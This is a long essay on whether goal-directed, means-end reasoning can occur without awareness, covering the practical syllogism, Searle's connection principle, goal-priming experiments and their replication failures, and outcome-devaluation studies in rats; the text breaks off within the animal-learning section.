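# Goal-Directed Reasoning Without Awareness

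## What means-end reasoning is and what counts as non-conscious

Means-end reasoning is the step from wanting something to doing something to get it. Someone who wants to reach Leeds by noon, and knows that the 9:15 train arrives in time, takes the 9:15. Philosophers regard this as a central pattern of practical reason, the capacity to work out what to do, as distinct from theoretical reason, which concerns what is true. The end, or goal, is the result the person acts to achieve, in this case reaching Leeds by noon. A means-end belief is a representation, conscious or not, that doing one thing would bring about another or help to, such as the traveler's knowledge about the train.

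People sometimes reason from ends to means consciously and step by step, which is deliberation. Much of the time, they act for an end without having thought the matter through, and occasionally without noticing that they are acting at all. According to the shared-form claim, conscious and non-conscious processes follow the same form of practical reason. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "form" and "non-conscious" mean, and both words have several senses.

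Lumer (2019), in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, describes a teacher who paces back and forth, absorbed in his lecture, and opens a window without being aware of it. Suppose the room had grown stuffy. The teacher might later be surprised to find the window open, though his audience would not be.

### The practical syllogism

Three lines are enough to set out why the action makes sense:

- End: fresher air in the room.
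- Means-end belief: opening this window would let fresher air in.
- Conclusion: the lecturer opens the window.

The last line stands for the movement itself, not for a thought that he ought to open the window. This idea goes back to Chapter 7 of Aristotle's *De Motu Animalium*, a short work on how animals move. Aristotle asks why thought sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not, and compares acting with drawing a conclusion in science. In science, two premises lead the thinker to grasp a truth, while in action, one premise about what is good and another about what is possible lead straight to doing something, as long as nothing compels or prevents it. A person wants to drink, sees that this is drink, and drinks at once. A longer example works backwards from the end. Someone needs a covering and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat and must make one. To have the coat he must first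 have B, and to have B he must have A, so he starts by getting A.

In the same chapter, Aristotle allows for cases like the lecturer's. He writes that the mind does not stop to consider an obvious premise, so a man who thinks that walking is good for man does not dwell on the fact that he is a man. He adds that people act quickly when they act without reflection.

Aristotle never used the phrase "practical syllogism", and interpreters disagree about what the pattern is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025) treats it as an account of what sets an animal moving, whether insect or human. On this view, the premises stand for a desire and a perception, which together trigger the movement. Deliberation is also just a more demanding way for humans to arrive at the thought of something worth pursuing here and now. Grimi (2012), in *The Rediscovery of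 Practical Syllogism in G.E.M. Anscombe’s Philosophy*, treats the practical syllogism as a formal representation of the thinking that underlies human action and denies that it is a causal explanation. If the encyclopedia is right, a practical syllogism could occur in someone who is thinking about something else.

The pattern is invalid by the standards of ordinary logic. Grimi gives the example of someone who needs a car. All Ferraris are cars, but it does not follow that he needs a Ferrari. Likewise, the lecturer could have propped the door open. Small (2022) argues in *The Practicality of Practical Inference* that this is not a defect. A means has to be enough to achieve the end, but it need not be the only thing that would. Further facts, such as a road drill under the window, can also defeat the conclusion. The syllogism shows what was good about opening the window, given the end, but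 not that the lecturer had to open it.

### Anscombe's order

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe revived the pattern in her book *Intention* (1957). In one of her examples, which Small discusses at length, a person reasons that the Hereford market has good Jersey cows, and so goes there. Anscombe rejects the version that begins with "I want a Jersey cow" as a premise. The fact about the market supports going only for someone who wants a Jersey; a person who hoped to run the farm into the ground might stay away because of the same fact. The end determines what the premises support, and is not itself a premise. On this account the lecturer has to want fresher air, but he does not have to have noticed that he wants it.

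Anscombe also writes that a person would very rarely go through all the steps of the pattern, and that Aristotle's account would in general be "quite absurd" as a description of actual mental processes. She values the account for bringing out an "order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions".

Anscombe illustrates this order with a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, pumps to fill a house's cistern with poisoned water, and fills the cistern to poison the people inside. She counts this as one action under four descriptions, each related to the next as means to end. An action has endlessly many true descriptions, as Frey (2023) explains, and Anscombe finds the intentional ones by asking "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. In *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, Thompson (1998) says that asking this question reveals the order in reverse.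 The lecturer is reaching for the catch to open the window, and opening the window to let in air. Someone reasoning from the end would start with letting in air and finish with reaching for the catch.

A means-end explanation can therefore be correct even if the agent had no matching sequence of thoughts. Suppose a student says that the lecturer opened the window to let some air in. She could be right even if all his thoughts at the time were about the French Revolution. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe’s Intention*, stresses that means-end order belongs to a form of description of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* surveys the work of Candace Vogler, who derives the logic of practical reasons from the structure of actions rather than from the workings of the mind. Chopping nuts is rational as a step towards making a salad,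 but chopping more of them once the salad is ready is not, and we can establish this without knowing what the cook was thinking.

Anscombe's remark does not settle the lecturer's case, though, because she describes an order that the agent knows. Small reads her as holding that the man at the pump does, in a sense, think the reasoning we reconstruct for him. It represents what he knew he was doing and why, even though it goes beyond what ran through his mind. A lecturer who does not know that he is opening a window seems to lack this knowledge, which Anscombe calls practical knowledge. Anyone who wants to extend her account to him has to argue that the order can exist without it.

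### What the shared-form claim could mean

The most modest version of the claim is about explanation. A means-end account fits the non-conscious case just as it fits the deliberate one: the lecturer opened the window to let in air, as he might have done after stopping to think. It would count in favour of this claim if his action varied with the end and with the facts about the means, so that he would have left the window alone in a cold room. It would count against it if he opened that window every time he passed, whatever the weather, or if explaining an action by reasons requires that the agent know of the action. The modest version may be too easy to satisfy. A plant that turns its leaves to the light also does something that serves a result, and if the same form of explanation fits the plant, then its fitting the lecturer tells us little about practical reason.

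The claim is stronger if it concerns the kind of process. Something in the lecturer must then represent fresher air as the end and opening the window as a way to get it, and the two representations must together produce the movement, without his being aware of any of this. Lumer defends this version. He thinks the inference from an aim and a sufficient means to an action is simple enough for non-conscious processing, and that what he calls unconscious deliberation resembles conscious deliberation in many respects, because it also evaluates possible actions by their consequences. The obvious alternative is that the sight of the window sets off a learned routine. Lumer answers that the situation is probably too singular to trigger a routine the lecturer already has. This is not very convincing as it stands, because lecturers often open windows in stuffy rooms, and a response learned in one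 room may well carry over to another.

Better evidence would come from changing one element of the scene and keeping the rest the same. If the person stops acting as soon as the result loses its value, or acts differently in a familiar setting after learning a new fact about the means, then a representation of the end or the means is probably guiding the action. If the person keeps responding to the old cue, that suggests habit.

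The boldest version is that non-conscious processes can do whatever conscious deliberation can do. Lumer rejects it, arguing that unconscious deliberation is primitive. It compares a single option with doing nothing, considers one desired consequence, and may settle for any effective means. He attributes this partly to its lack of access to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is the system that makes information available to many specialised brain processes at once. The lecturer may know that the microphone by the window will pick up the traffic, but that knowledge doesn't affect the choice. To support the bold version, experimenters would have to find people weighing several options, or chaining several steps, without awareness. Performance that held up for one step but collapsed at two would be evidence against it. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious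 Processing* describes opinion as swinging like a pendulum between researchers who argue for high-level unconscious processes and those who attribute most of the findings to faulty methods.

A process can resemble deliberation in how it works or in what it can achieve, without resembling it in both. It might work just as deliberation does but be unable to go beyond one step, which is roughly Lumer's position. Another process might achieve everything deliberation does by a different method, as a pocket calculator reaches the same total as an accountant.

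### Ways of being non-conscious

A person is aware of a state if they can report it or use it freely in thought. A state they can't report or use this way is non-conscious, whatever the reason.

Sometimes the person never perceives the stimulus. If the projector in the lecture hall flashed the word "stuffy" for a few hundredths of a second and then covered it with a jumble of letters, the lecturer might see only the jumble. Psychologists call such a stimulus subliminal. At other times the person perceives the stimulus but doesn't notice its effect. For example, the lecturer sees a student in the front row fanning herself and goes to the window without realising that seeing her made him do so. Lumer calls both cases "unconscious priming" because the influence goes unnoticed in each.

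In the original example, the window is in full view, but the lecturer is focused on his lecture. If a colleague called out to him, he could probably say at once what he was doing. Lumer describes some such states as preconscious, meaning that the person can often retrieve them. The example is therefore less clear-cut than it looks, because a man who could report his action as soon as he was asked is closer to awareness than one who could not report it at all.

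In repression, by contrast, a person keeps a motive out of awareness because of what it is a motive for, according to the psychoanalytic view. There are also processes that nobody could report under any prompting. For example, as the lecturer reaches for the catch, his brain fits the opening of his hand to the catch's width, and he has no conscious access to that process.

Evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about another. A subliminal word may influence a choice that the person still makes consciously. Lumer argues that this happens in many priming experiments, where participants decide consciously but are unaware of the influence. In the lecturer's case, the decision itself would have to be non-conscious, which requires separate evidence.

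Awareness in this sense also differs from felt experience, or what it is like to feel warm or see red. Philosophers often call the first access consciousness and the second phenomenal consciousness. The stale air may have felt unpleasant to the lecturer all along, although he did not notice it and could not have mentioned it, or he may have felt nothing. Experimenters have to rely on what people say or do, so they measure awareness and need a further argument to conclude anything about feeling.

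### Measuring awareness

Experimenters have two main ways to establish that someone was unaware of a stimulus. They can ask people what they saw, and count them as unaware if they report no experience of the stimulus. Or they can set a forced-choice test, in which participants must say, for instance, whether a shape was a square or a circle, guessing if necessary, and count them as unaware if they do no better than chance. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* calls the first kind of measure subjective and the second objective. According to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, researchers commonly assume that the objective measure is the more conservative standard.

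Suppose a participant insists that she saw nothing, yet picks the right shape 60% of the time over enough trials to rule out luck. She perceived the shape non-consciously by the subjective measure, but was aware of it by the objective measure. *New methods, old questions*, a 2025 review, describes this disagreement using d′, a statistic for how well someone tells stimuli apart, which is zero at chance. When a participant reports no awareness, a d′ above zero is evidence of unconscious perception on the subjective approach and of awareness on the objective one. In an early experiment that the review describes, participants compared pressures on the finger and rated their experience from 0 to 3, and they did better than chance even when they reported no awareness. In another, people who saw only a faint blur could still identify letters and digits better than chance.

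Both measures can mislead. People differ in how much they need to see before they say they saw anything, so someone who reports seeing nothing may have seen something but been unsure of it. Forced-choice scores can overstate awareness, because a guess may draw on information the guesser is unaware of. An experimenter who insists on chance performance would then exclude the cases she is looking for. Chance performance is also hard to prove, because a short test can miss a small ability.

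Sandberg and colleagues measured the gap by reanalysing an earlier experiment, described in *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge*. Participants saw a circle, square, triangle or diamond for one of twelve durations between 16 and 192 milliseconds, followed by a mask combining all four shapes. They named the shape, then rated their awareness of it, rated their confidence, or placed a wager on their answer. On all three scales, the curves for reported awareness lagged behind the curves for accuracy. The size of the lag may depend on the task. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* suggests that reports should lag behind performance when people judge a single stimulus, where non-conscious information can help them, but might match it when people must say at which of two moments the stimulus appeared. There is little systematic research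 on this so far.

Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, attribute the long dispute over the scope of unconscious processing partly to this diversity of methods. They come from a range of theoretical backgrounds, and they offer ten recommendations and list nine open issues. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomes most of the recommendations but expects the disagreement to outlast them because it extends to theoretical foundations. He seems to have a point, since both sides can accept the score of the participant with 60 correct guesses and still disagree about whether she was aware.

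Neither measure suits the lecturer very well. He can see the window, so there is no hidden stimulus to test him on. Asking him mid-sentence would draw his attention to what his hand is doing, and asking him after the lecture would test his memory. If he says he doesn't remember opening the window, he may have been unaware of it at the time, or he may have been aware of it for a second or two and then forgotten.

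## Having a goal without being aware of it

The pattern of means-end reasoning fits the lecturer who opens a window without noticing only if he wants fresher air. People often want things they aren't thinking about. Throughout the lecture, he wants to keep his job and be home for dinner without thinking of either. But those wants aren't moving him to act at that moment, whereas his desire for fresh air has to make him cross the room. An argument by the American philosopher John Searle implies that an unconscious desire cannot cause action, at least not as a desire. Experimental psychologists have reported that showing people a few words can start them pursuing a goal without their knowing it.

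### Searle's connection principle

In a 1990 article and a 1992 book, Searle defended the connection principle, which says that a mental state can be unconscious only if it could, in principle, become conscious. He was mainly arguing against linguists and psychologists who explain speech or vision by rules that people could never become aware of. Ordinary wants easily pass this test, but Searle's account of what they are while they are unconscious raises a difficulty.

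In philosophy, "intentionality" is the way a mental state is about something, as a belief may be about the Eiffel Tower and a desire may be for a drink. Searle sets aside cases in which we only talk as if a thing had such states, as when we say a plant "wants" light. If we took such talk literally, he argues, everything would count as mental. A real desire presents its object under some aspect, a feature of mental states that Searle calls their aspectual shape. For example, a child can want water without wanting H2O, even though water is H2O, because she may never have heard of H2O.

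Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, sets out the reasoning in small steps, which come to this:

1. Every intentional state, conscious or not, has an aspectual shape.
2. No facts about behaviour or neurons amount to a state's having one aspectual shape and not another.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, there is nothing in the person except neurons and their activity.
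4. The unconscious state has an aspectual shape all the same, or it would not be a desire for water.
5. It must therefore get its shape from its relation to something else, and the only candidate is the conscious thought that it could become.

On Searle's view, then, an unconscious desire for water is a brain state that can cause a conscious desire for water. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, reports Searle's own summary, that when we describe someone's unconscious beliefs or desires, we are describing what their brain is able to cause. Searle allows that repression or brain damage could permanently prevent the state from causing the conscious desire.

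Some condition in the lecturer's brain would have made him think "it's stuffy in here" if someone had interrupted him, and that condition may well have caused him to walk to the window. But on Searle's account, nothing in him presented the air as stale or the outside air as fresh as he walked. If Searle is right, the explanatory version of the shared-form claim might still hold, but the version about the kind of process would not.

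*Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) uses this consequence to argue against Searle. If an unconscious state has its aspect only because it can cause a conscious one, then while it is unconscious it lacks the aspect that psychologists need to explain behaviour. Suppose there was a fan on the desk, which would have cooled the lecturer without freshening the air. He went to the window because he wanted fresh air and not merely cool air. If that difference exists only in a thought he never had, it is hard to see how it could have made him choose the window over the fan.

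### Whether the brain can fix the aspect

Ludwig believes that the connection principle is true but that Searle's argument for it fails. The weak point is the claim that neurons are not sufficient to give an unconscious desire its aspect. Searle could mean that the aspect does not follow logically from a description of the neurons. It may not, but the neurons could still cause the desire to have that aspect, without any need for a possible conscious thought. Or Searle could mean that the neurons cannot cause it. If he means that no neurons ever can, then conscious desires lose their aspects too, and he contradicts his own view that the facts about the brain are always causally sufficient for the facts about the mind. If he means only the neurons behind unconscious states, he has assumed what he set out to prove. Searle replied to similar objections that a specification of neurons is not yet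 a specification of an aspect, but as Ludwig points out, this only restates the logical point.

González-Castán doubts that Searle has left anything mental for the word "unconscious" to describe. Searle wants unconscious desires to be real desires, just as blue T-shirts are real T-shirts. González-Castán argues that Searle's account instead makes them like false diamonds, which are not diamonds, because only neurons are present while a desire is unconscious. González-Castán adds that being able to produce a conscious desire does not make those neurons an unconscious desire, just as being able to produce a tree does not make a seed an unconscious tree.

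Another reply rejects step 2, as Ludwig says the philosopher Georges Rey and many others would. On this view, patterns of use and substitution can settle the aspect. Suppose a thirsty child has two flasks in front of her, one labelled "water" and the other "H2O". She drinks only from the first, and leaves the second alone even when the first is empty. Once somebody explains that H2O is water, she drinks from either. A chemist who needed H2O for an experiment would have treated the flasks differently from the start. What a person accepts as a substitute, and what information changes her mind about it, reveal the aspect under which she wants the thing, whether or not she can report the desire. The lecturer would have left the fan alone, and he would not have opened the door if he had known that the corridor was just as stuffy.

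Searle can answer that such patterns are evidence of an aspect but do not constitute it, since two people might make all the same choices and still want the thing under different aspects. Perhaps they might, but an aspect that would make no difference to any choice, whatever the person learned, plays no part in working out what to do. The only differences that matter for means-end reasoning are those that show up in substitution, so I think the reply to Searle is right here, even if it leaves something out about conscious experience.

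An account of unconscious goals also has to exclude plants. A plant turns toward a lamp as readily as toward the sun, which is a kind of substitution, but new information about lamps will not change what it does. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* offers another way to give unconscious states content, drawn from the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions. Roughly, what a state is about depends on the past function for which selection preserved states of its kind, just as a heart is for pumping even when it pumps badly. This definition does not refer to consciousness. *Consciousness and the first person* questions the more basic assumption that only a conscious being can have a point of view.

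### One desire in two forms

Most of Searle's opponents hold that a desire can be conscious at one time and unconscious at another while remaining the same sort of state. In *Against Unconscious Volition*, Bayne (2024) calls this the gonochoric view of the mind, after the biological term for species in which every individual is either male or female. On this view, beliefs, desires, intentions and perceptions all come in conscious and unconscious forms. Bayne suspects that many philosophers accept some version of it, though few spell it out.

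The conscious and unconscious forms of a goal need not be equally capable. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore point out that people with a word on the tip of their tongue can guess its first letter, stress and number of syllables better than chance. On one explanation, each word has a stored representation with a level of activation. Below a threshold it influences guesses, and above the threshold the word comes to mind. The content is the same in both cases, but the effects are very different. Fodor and Lepore use this case to argue against Searle that an unconscious event might not have been able to be conscious, just as a whisper could not have been a shout, even if both carry the same message. The case also challenges the simple view that a goal works the same way in both forms. A desire for fresh air might keep its content outside awareness but be able to do much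 less than it could within awareness.

Bayne rejects the view that volitions, the representations that start and guide an action as it happens, can be either conscious or unconscious. He distinguishes them from intentions, which are standing attitudes that can persist even when nothing is on the person's mind. Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal think volitions can take either form, and Peter Carruthers defends something close to the view that they are always unconscious. Bayne's test case is anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the tissue connecting the two halves of the brain. One of the patient's hands grasps door knobs, or lifts a cup of tea that the patient knows is too hot to drink, while the patient tries to restrain it with the other hand. Something in the patient represents a goal and guides the hand towards it, but Bayne denies that this is volition because the patient's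 beliefs and intentions don't influence the movement. Someone who reaches for a doughnut against his own resolution will stop if he hears that it is poisoned, but as far as Bayne knows, such news has no effect on an anarchic hand.

He generalises from this. Volition belongs to the whole person, not merely to part of the brain, and whatever belongs to the whole person must be able to contribute to the central coordination of what she does. Only conscious representations can contribute to that coordination directly, so he concludes that there are no unconscious volitions.

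The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which Bayne supports mainly by analogy with perception, where information seems to reach a person's judgement and plans only when it is conscious. Anyone who thinks the lecturer's want of fresh air was connected to his other aims will deny that premise. The argument also doesn't apply to standing intentions, so the lecturer could have a goal he isn't aware of and still be conscious, at the edge of his attention, of reaching for the catch. Psychologists would do well to meet Bayne's requirement that a goal belonging to the person should respond to her other aims and to what she knows.

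### How a cue might activate a goal

Priming is the unnoticed influence of a cue. Cognitive psychologists first studied it with words, where reading one word speeds up the response to a related one. Social psychologists then studied how it affects judgements of people, and in the 1990s John Bargh and his colleagues extended the idea to behaviour. In one experiment, students unscrambled sentences and then had to fetch an experimenter who was busy chatting. Those whose sentences contained words about rudeness were more likely to interrupt.

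Bargh proposed that goals work in a similar way. Someone who has often tried to do well in exams comes to associate exams with trying to do well. Eventually the association is strong enough for an exam setting, or a word connected with exams, to activate the goal without her deciding to pursue it. The goal should then keep her at the task and lead her to favour the means that serve it, just as a consciously chosen goal does.

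In *From Primed Concepts to Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues contrast this with a simpler mechanism, in which the thought of a behaviour makes the behaviour more likely. That could explain the interruptions without any goal. But a goal should have more effect when the person values the result, and it should last, or even grow stronger, until she achieves it, whereas the effect of a merely activated word fades within minutes. In one series of consumer studies they describe, words about thrift or prestige affected choices more after eight minutes than after three.

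A cue that brings a result to mind does not by itself explain why a person would work for it. Custers and Aarts, two Dutch psychologists, attribute the motivation to positive feeling and review the evidence in *The Unconscious Will* (2010). On their account, when the idea of a result becomes active together with something pleasant, the pleasantness marks the result as worth having, and the person works harder to get it. They argue that neither the activation nor the marking requires awareness.

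Takarada and Nozaki (2024), in *Unconscious goal pursuit strengthens voluntary force during sustained maximal effort*, used this method on 17 students in Japan. Each student squeezed a handgrip as hard as possible for about four minutes while watching a screen. Verbs such as "to strive" appeared for 33 milliseconds between strings of random letters, followed by a word the student could plainly see. In one condition, the verbs always came before pleasant adjectives such as "fantastic". In another, the verbs came before neutral words and the pleasant adjectives followed random letters, so the two were never paired. A third condition had no exertion verbs. Pairing the verbs with pleasant adjectives increased grip force. It also shortened a pause in muscle activity after magnetic stimulation of the brain, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of less inhibition in the motor cortex.

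Computers ran the procedure, which reduces the risk that an experimenter's hopes influenced the result. The check on awareness is weaker, because Takarada and Nozaki used 44 other participants to test whether people could detect the verbs. Those participants scored 50.09%, almost exactly chance, but some of the 17 may have been better at detecting the verbs. All 17 were also already squeezing as hard as they could because the experimenters had asked them to, so the verbs did not give them a new goal.

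### The selfish goal

In *The Selfish Goal*, Huang and Bargh (2014) built a general theory on findings of this kind. They describe goals as psychological processes that guide a person's behaviour towards particular results, whether or not those results serve the person's overall interests. The title recalls Richard Dawkins's selfish gene. Goals have no interests of their own, and Huang and Bargh write only that goals influence people "as if" the goals were selfish.

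The theory has four principles. First, goals can guide behaviour without awareness or control. Second, the most active goal reorganises what the person notices in ways that help complete it. Third, conscious and unconscious pursuit have a similar structure, because conscious goals evolved from unconscious ones. Fourth, a person's conduct will look inconsistent over the long run, because different goals take over at different times. For example, a man may refuse cake at lunch and eat three slices at a party that evening because a different goal is active, not because he has changed his mind about cake.

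The claim about structure is close to the shared-form claim, with an evolutionary explanation added. But Srinivasan (2014), in *Are there really autonomous "unconscious" goals that drive behavior?*, doubts that the goals in these experiments operate on their own. He describes control as a hierarchy, with conscious intentions at the top and narrower goals beneath them. A participant agrees to do a task and consciously starts it, and a primed goal may affect her behaviour only because that higher intention has already activated the relevant lower processes. If so, the primed goal's effect should shrink when she has to do a second, demanding task at the same time. Srinivasan also finds the evidence of unawareness weak, since most studies report only that participants failed a separate test of whether they could classify the hidden words.

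Bayne's view of anarchic hands, if right, raises a further difficulty. The more selfish a goal is, in Huang and Bargh's sense, the less it responds to the person's other aims, and the more her behaviour resembles that of the patient whose hand lifts the scalding tea. If the goal didn't respond to her other aims at all, the process would be a poor candidate for practical reasoning by *her*. To support the shared-form claim, a non-conscious goal has to give way when something more important is at stake, as conscious goals often do.

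### The achievement experiment and its replications

The best-known evidence for goal priming comes from an experiment that Bargh and colleagues published in 2001, which Lumer describes. Participants began with a word-search puzzle, a ten-by-ten grid of letters with 13 listed words to find. For one group the list included "win", "compete", "succeed", "strive", "attain", "achieve" and "master". The control group looked for neutral words. Everyone then had ten minutes for each of three more grids, each hiding ten words on a theme (foods, insects or colours). The group that had seen the achievement words found 26 words on average, against 21.5 for the control group. No participant suspected that the first puzzle had influenced the later ones.

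Harris and colleagues tried to repeat the result in 2013 and failed twice. FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that their first experiment, with 98 participants, found no effect, and that the averages differed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Bargh and colleagues had reported that the effect grew when five minutes passed between the words and the test, which suggests a goal because the effect of merely reading a word should fade. Harris and colleagues tested for this growth in their second experiment and did not find it.

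Two failures are too few to judge a whole method. In 2016, Weingarten and colleagues combined 352 results from 133 studies, some of them unpublished, in which people came across words linked to a behaviour or a goal and then did something that researchers could measure. They left out studies that measured only attitudes or intentions. The average effect was a Cohen's d of about 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means that about 64 in 100 people who came across the words would score above the control group's average, compared with 50 if the words had no effect.

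Researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, so Weingarten and colleagues also checked for publication bias, and concluded that it had inflated the average effect only slightly. The results fitted goal activation better than mere word activation, because there was some evidence that the effects lasted and they were stronger for outcomes that people valued. The effects did not depend on how likely people thought they were to succeed.

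Such checks have to estimate the missing studies from the ones available. Preregistration is a more direct remedy, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect data. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, a critical reassessment from 2026, cites a 2023 meta-analysis of priming by Dai and colleagues in which the preregistered studies, most of them replications, had an average effect of 0.02. With an effect of that size, about 51 in 100 primed people would score above the control average.

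The reassessment deals with another of Bargh's findings, from 1996, that students walk more slowly after reading words about old age. Few people have the goal of walking slowly, so this is evidence about priming in general and only indirectly about goals. The two original experiments had 30 participants each and very large effects, 1.04 and 0.79. In 2012 Doyen and colleagues measured walking speed with automatic equipment and found an effect only when they led the experimenters to expect one. Replication Index combined 15 tests from 12 studies published up to that year, corrected for publication bias, and estimated an effect of 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.71. If the true effect were 0.42, two experiments of 30 people would both succeed only about 4% of the time.

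The same source describes how earlier failures had escaped notice. In several studies the old-age words made no significant difference overall but did under some special condition, for instance among people who scored high on self-consciousness, and the researchers published that condition as a discovery. This is a reason for caution about the finding that valued goals produce larger priming effects. If researchers report that priming works for people who care about the goal whenever they find no overall effect, the published studies will show that pattern whether or not it is real.

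In 2012 Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate who had featured priming in a best-selling book, urged Bargh and other leading researchers to run large replications. They never did so together. The preregistered studies may have concentrated on the least robust effects, and some others may be genuine. Lumer, who knows about the failures, still thinks it unlikely that every priming effect is an artefact. But the 2016 average of 0.35 comes from a literature in which successful studies were more likely to be published, whereas the preregistered average, which avoids this bias, is only 0.02. The achievement effect as Bargh and colleagues reported it should not count as established.

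### A goal, or a nudge to a conscious decision

Even if the extra four and a half words were a real effect, the participants knew they were looking for as many words as they could find, as they had agreed to do. They were unaware only of the first puzzle's influence. Someone can know that she feels ambitious this morning without knowing what made her feel that way.

Lumer offers several explanations of the result in which participants made all their decisions consciously. The achievement words might have put people in an energetic mood, so that only effective methods came to mind when they wondered how to tackle the grid. The words might have aroused a general desire to do well, with the same effect. Or they might still have been active in participants' minds when the task became difficult, leading them to consciously set themselves the goal of a high score.

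He also describes a case in which nobody aims at achievement. The words make one option stand out, such as searching the grid row by row, and a participant picks it because it occurred to her first or looked less tiring. Searching row by row happens to find more words, so an experimenter who compares the averages sees a group choosing achievement, although none of them chose the option as a way to achieve more. The child with the two flasks raises the same issue. The result of a choice does not show which feature of the option the person wanted, so the experimenter has to vary the alternatives to find out.

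Other cues might work by changing how people see their situation. Someone who has just read hostile words may take the next stranger for a rival and adjust her standards of behaviour. She may also slip into a role, or give one feature of an option more weight than usual. Lumer thinks such influences go unnoticed because people rarely calculate when they choose. They form an overall impression, and whatever is active in the mind at the time can influence it. He adds that most priming experiments offer choices between options of about equal value, where a small influence is enough to decide the choice and the participant loses nothing by it. If a cue led her towards something clearly worse, she would probably notice and correct for it.

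These explanations show that the standard tests can distinguish goals from word associations but can't establish whether the person was aware of the goal. Researchers look for effects that last through a delay and depend on how much the person values the result, because a goal has those properties and a briefly activated word does not. But a conscious goal has them too. If the achievement words led someone to decide to do her best, her determination would also survive a five-minute wait and would be stronger if she cared about doing well.

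Some of the findings that seem more reliable fit Lumer's reading fairly well. Weingarten and colleagues mention studies in which priming a particular drink affected what people drank only if they were thirsty. A thirsty person generally knows she is thirsty. The cue may only bring one drink to mind before the others, and she then satisfies a desire she is fully aware of. In the handgrip experiment, the students knew they were supposed to squeeze hard, and the hidden verbs could have helped them carry out that conscious goal more forcefully without adding another.

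None of this rules out non-conscious goals, but it does suggest what a convincing experiment would need. Participants would have to pursue a goal that the task had not already given them, and deny pursuing it when asked at the time, not merely deny that the cue had influenced them. They would also have to pass the tests proposed for the lecturer by adjusting their behavior when the means or the value of the result changed. The word-search experiment tested none of this. Its participants were told to find words, had nothing else to do, and encountered nothing that made finding words pointless.

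## Learning which actions bring which results

A rat cannot report what it wants or what it knows about a lever, so psychologists who study animals have had to look for goals in behaviour alone. They change what an action causes, or how much the animal values the result, and watch whether the action changes too. A goal-directed action depends on knowledge of its result and on that result's current value. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because the response was rewarded in the past, whatever the current value of its result.

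### The criteria

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that nobody should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires without experimental evidence for both. Their paper *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995) restates the requirement that the action come from "the rational interaction of an instrumental belief and a desire". An instrumental belief is a belief that an action leads to a result, for instance that pressing the lever brings food. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, includes both parts as the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine put them in terms an experimenter can manipulate. According to *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, their 1994 definition requires an action to be sensitive both to the value of its outcome and to the contingency,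 meaning how far the outcome depends on the action.

Heyes and Dickinson set a strict test because people readily explain behaviour by belief and desire, even when sunflowers turn to the light. Behaviour that looks purposeful can still fail the test, as it did with one of their pigeons. The bird had learned that food followed a small visual signal, and it pecked at the signal. Under a new rule, each peck cancelled the food. The bird pecked, got no food and eventually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials. A pigeon that pecked because it believed pecking brought food would be unlikely to start again just after it had got food by not pecking.

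Neither criterion refers to consciousness. A rat can meet both whether or not it has any experience of wanting food, and a person could in principle meet both without being able to report the goal.

### Making the food worthless

The standard test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation, in which researchers make a result worthless and check whether the action that produced it immediately becomes less frequent. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

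The experimenters then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. As Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the rats ate the food and then became ill from an injection of lithium chloride. After several such pairings, they ate less of it. The experimental group developed an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group to the free food. When all the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, the experimental group pressed it less than the control group.

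Illness alone cannot explain this, because both groups had been ill. Adams and Dickinson also confirmed afterwards that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Most importantly, the lever no longer delivered pellets. If it had, a rat could have pressed it, tasted the bad food and learned to stop. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. In terms of the practical syllogism, the experimenters removed the end and left the means-end belief intact.

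Later experimenters often give each rat two actions that earn different foods. In the version that *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes, a rat gets an hour to eat up to 15 grams of one food, then ten minutes in which it can perform either action but neither earns food. If the rat cuts back only on the action that used to earn the food it just ate, tiredness alone can't explain the change.

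Balleine and colleagues found a complication when they trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar solution. Half the rats got an injection straight after drinking it that made them ill. The others got the injection six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected straight away did less of the second action, the one next to the reward, than the others, but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, every rat became ill straight after the sugar, and the half that tasted it again before the test did less of the first action as well.

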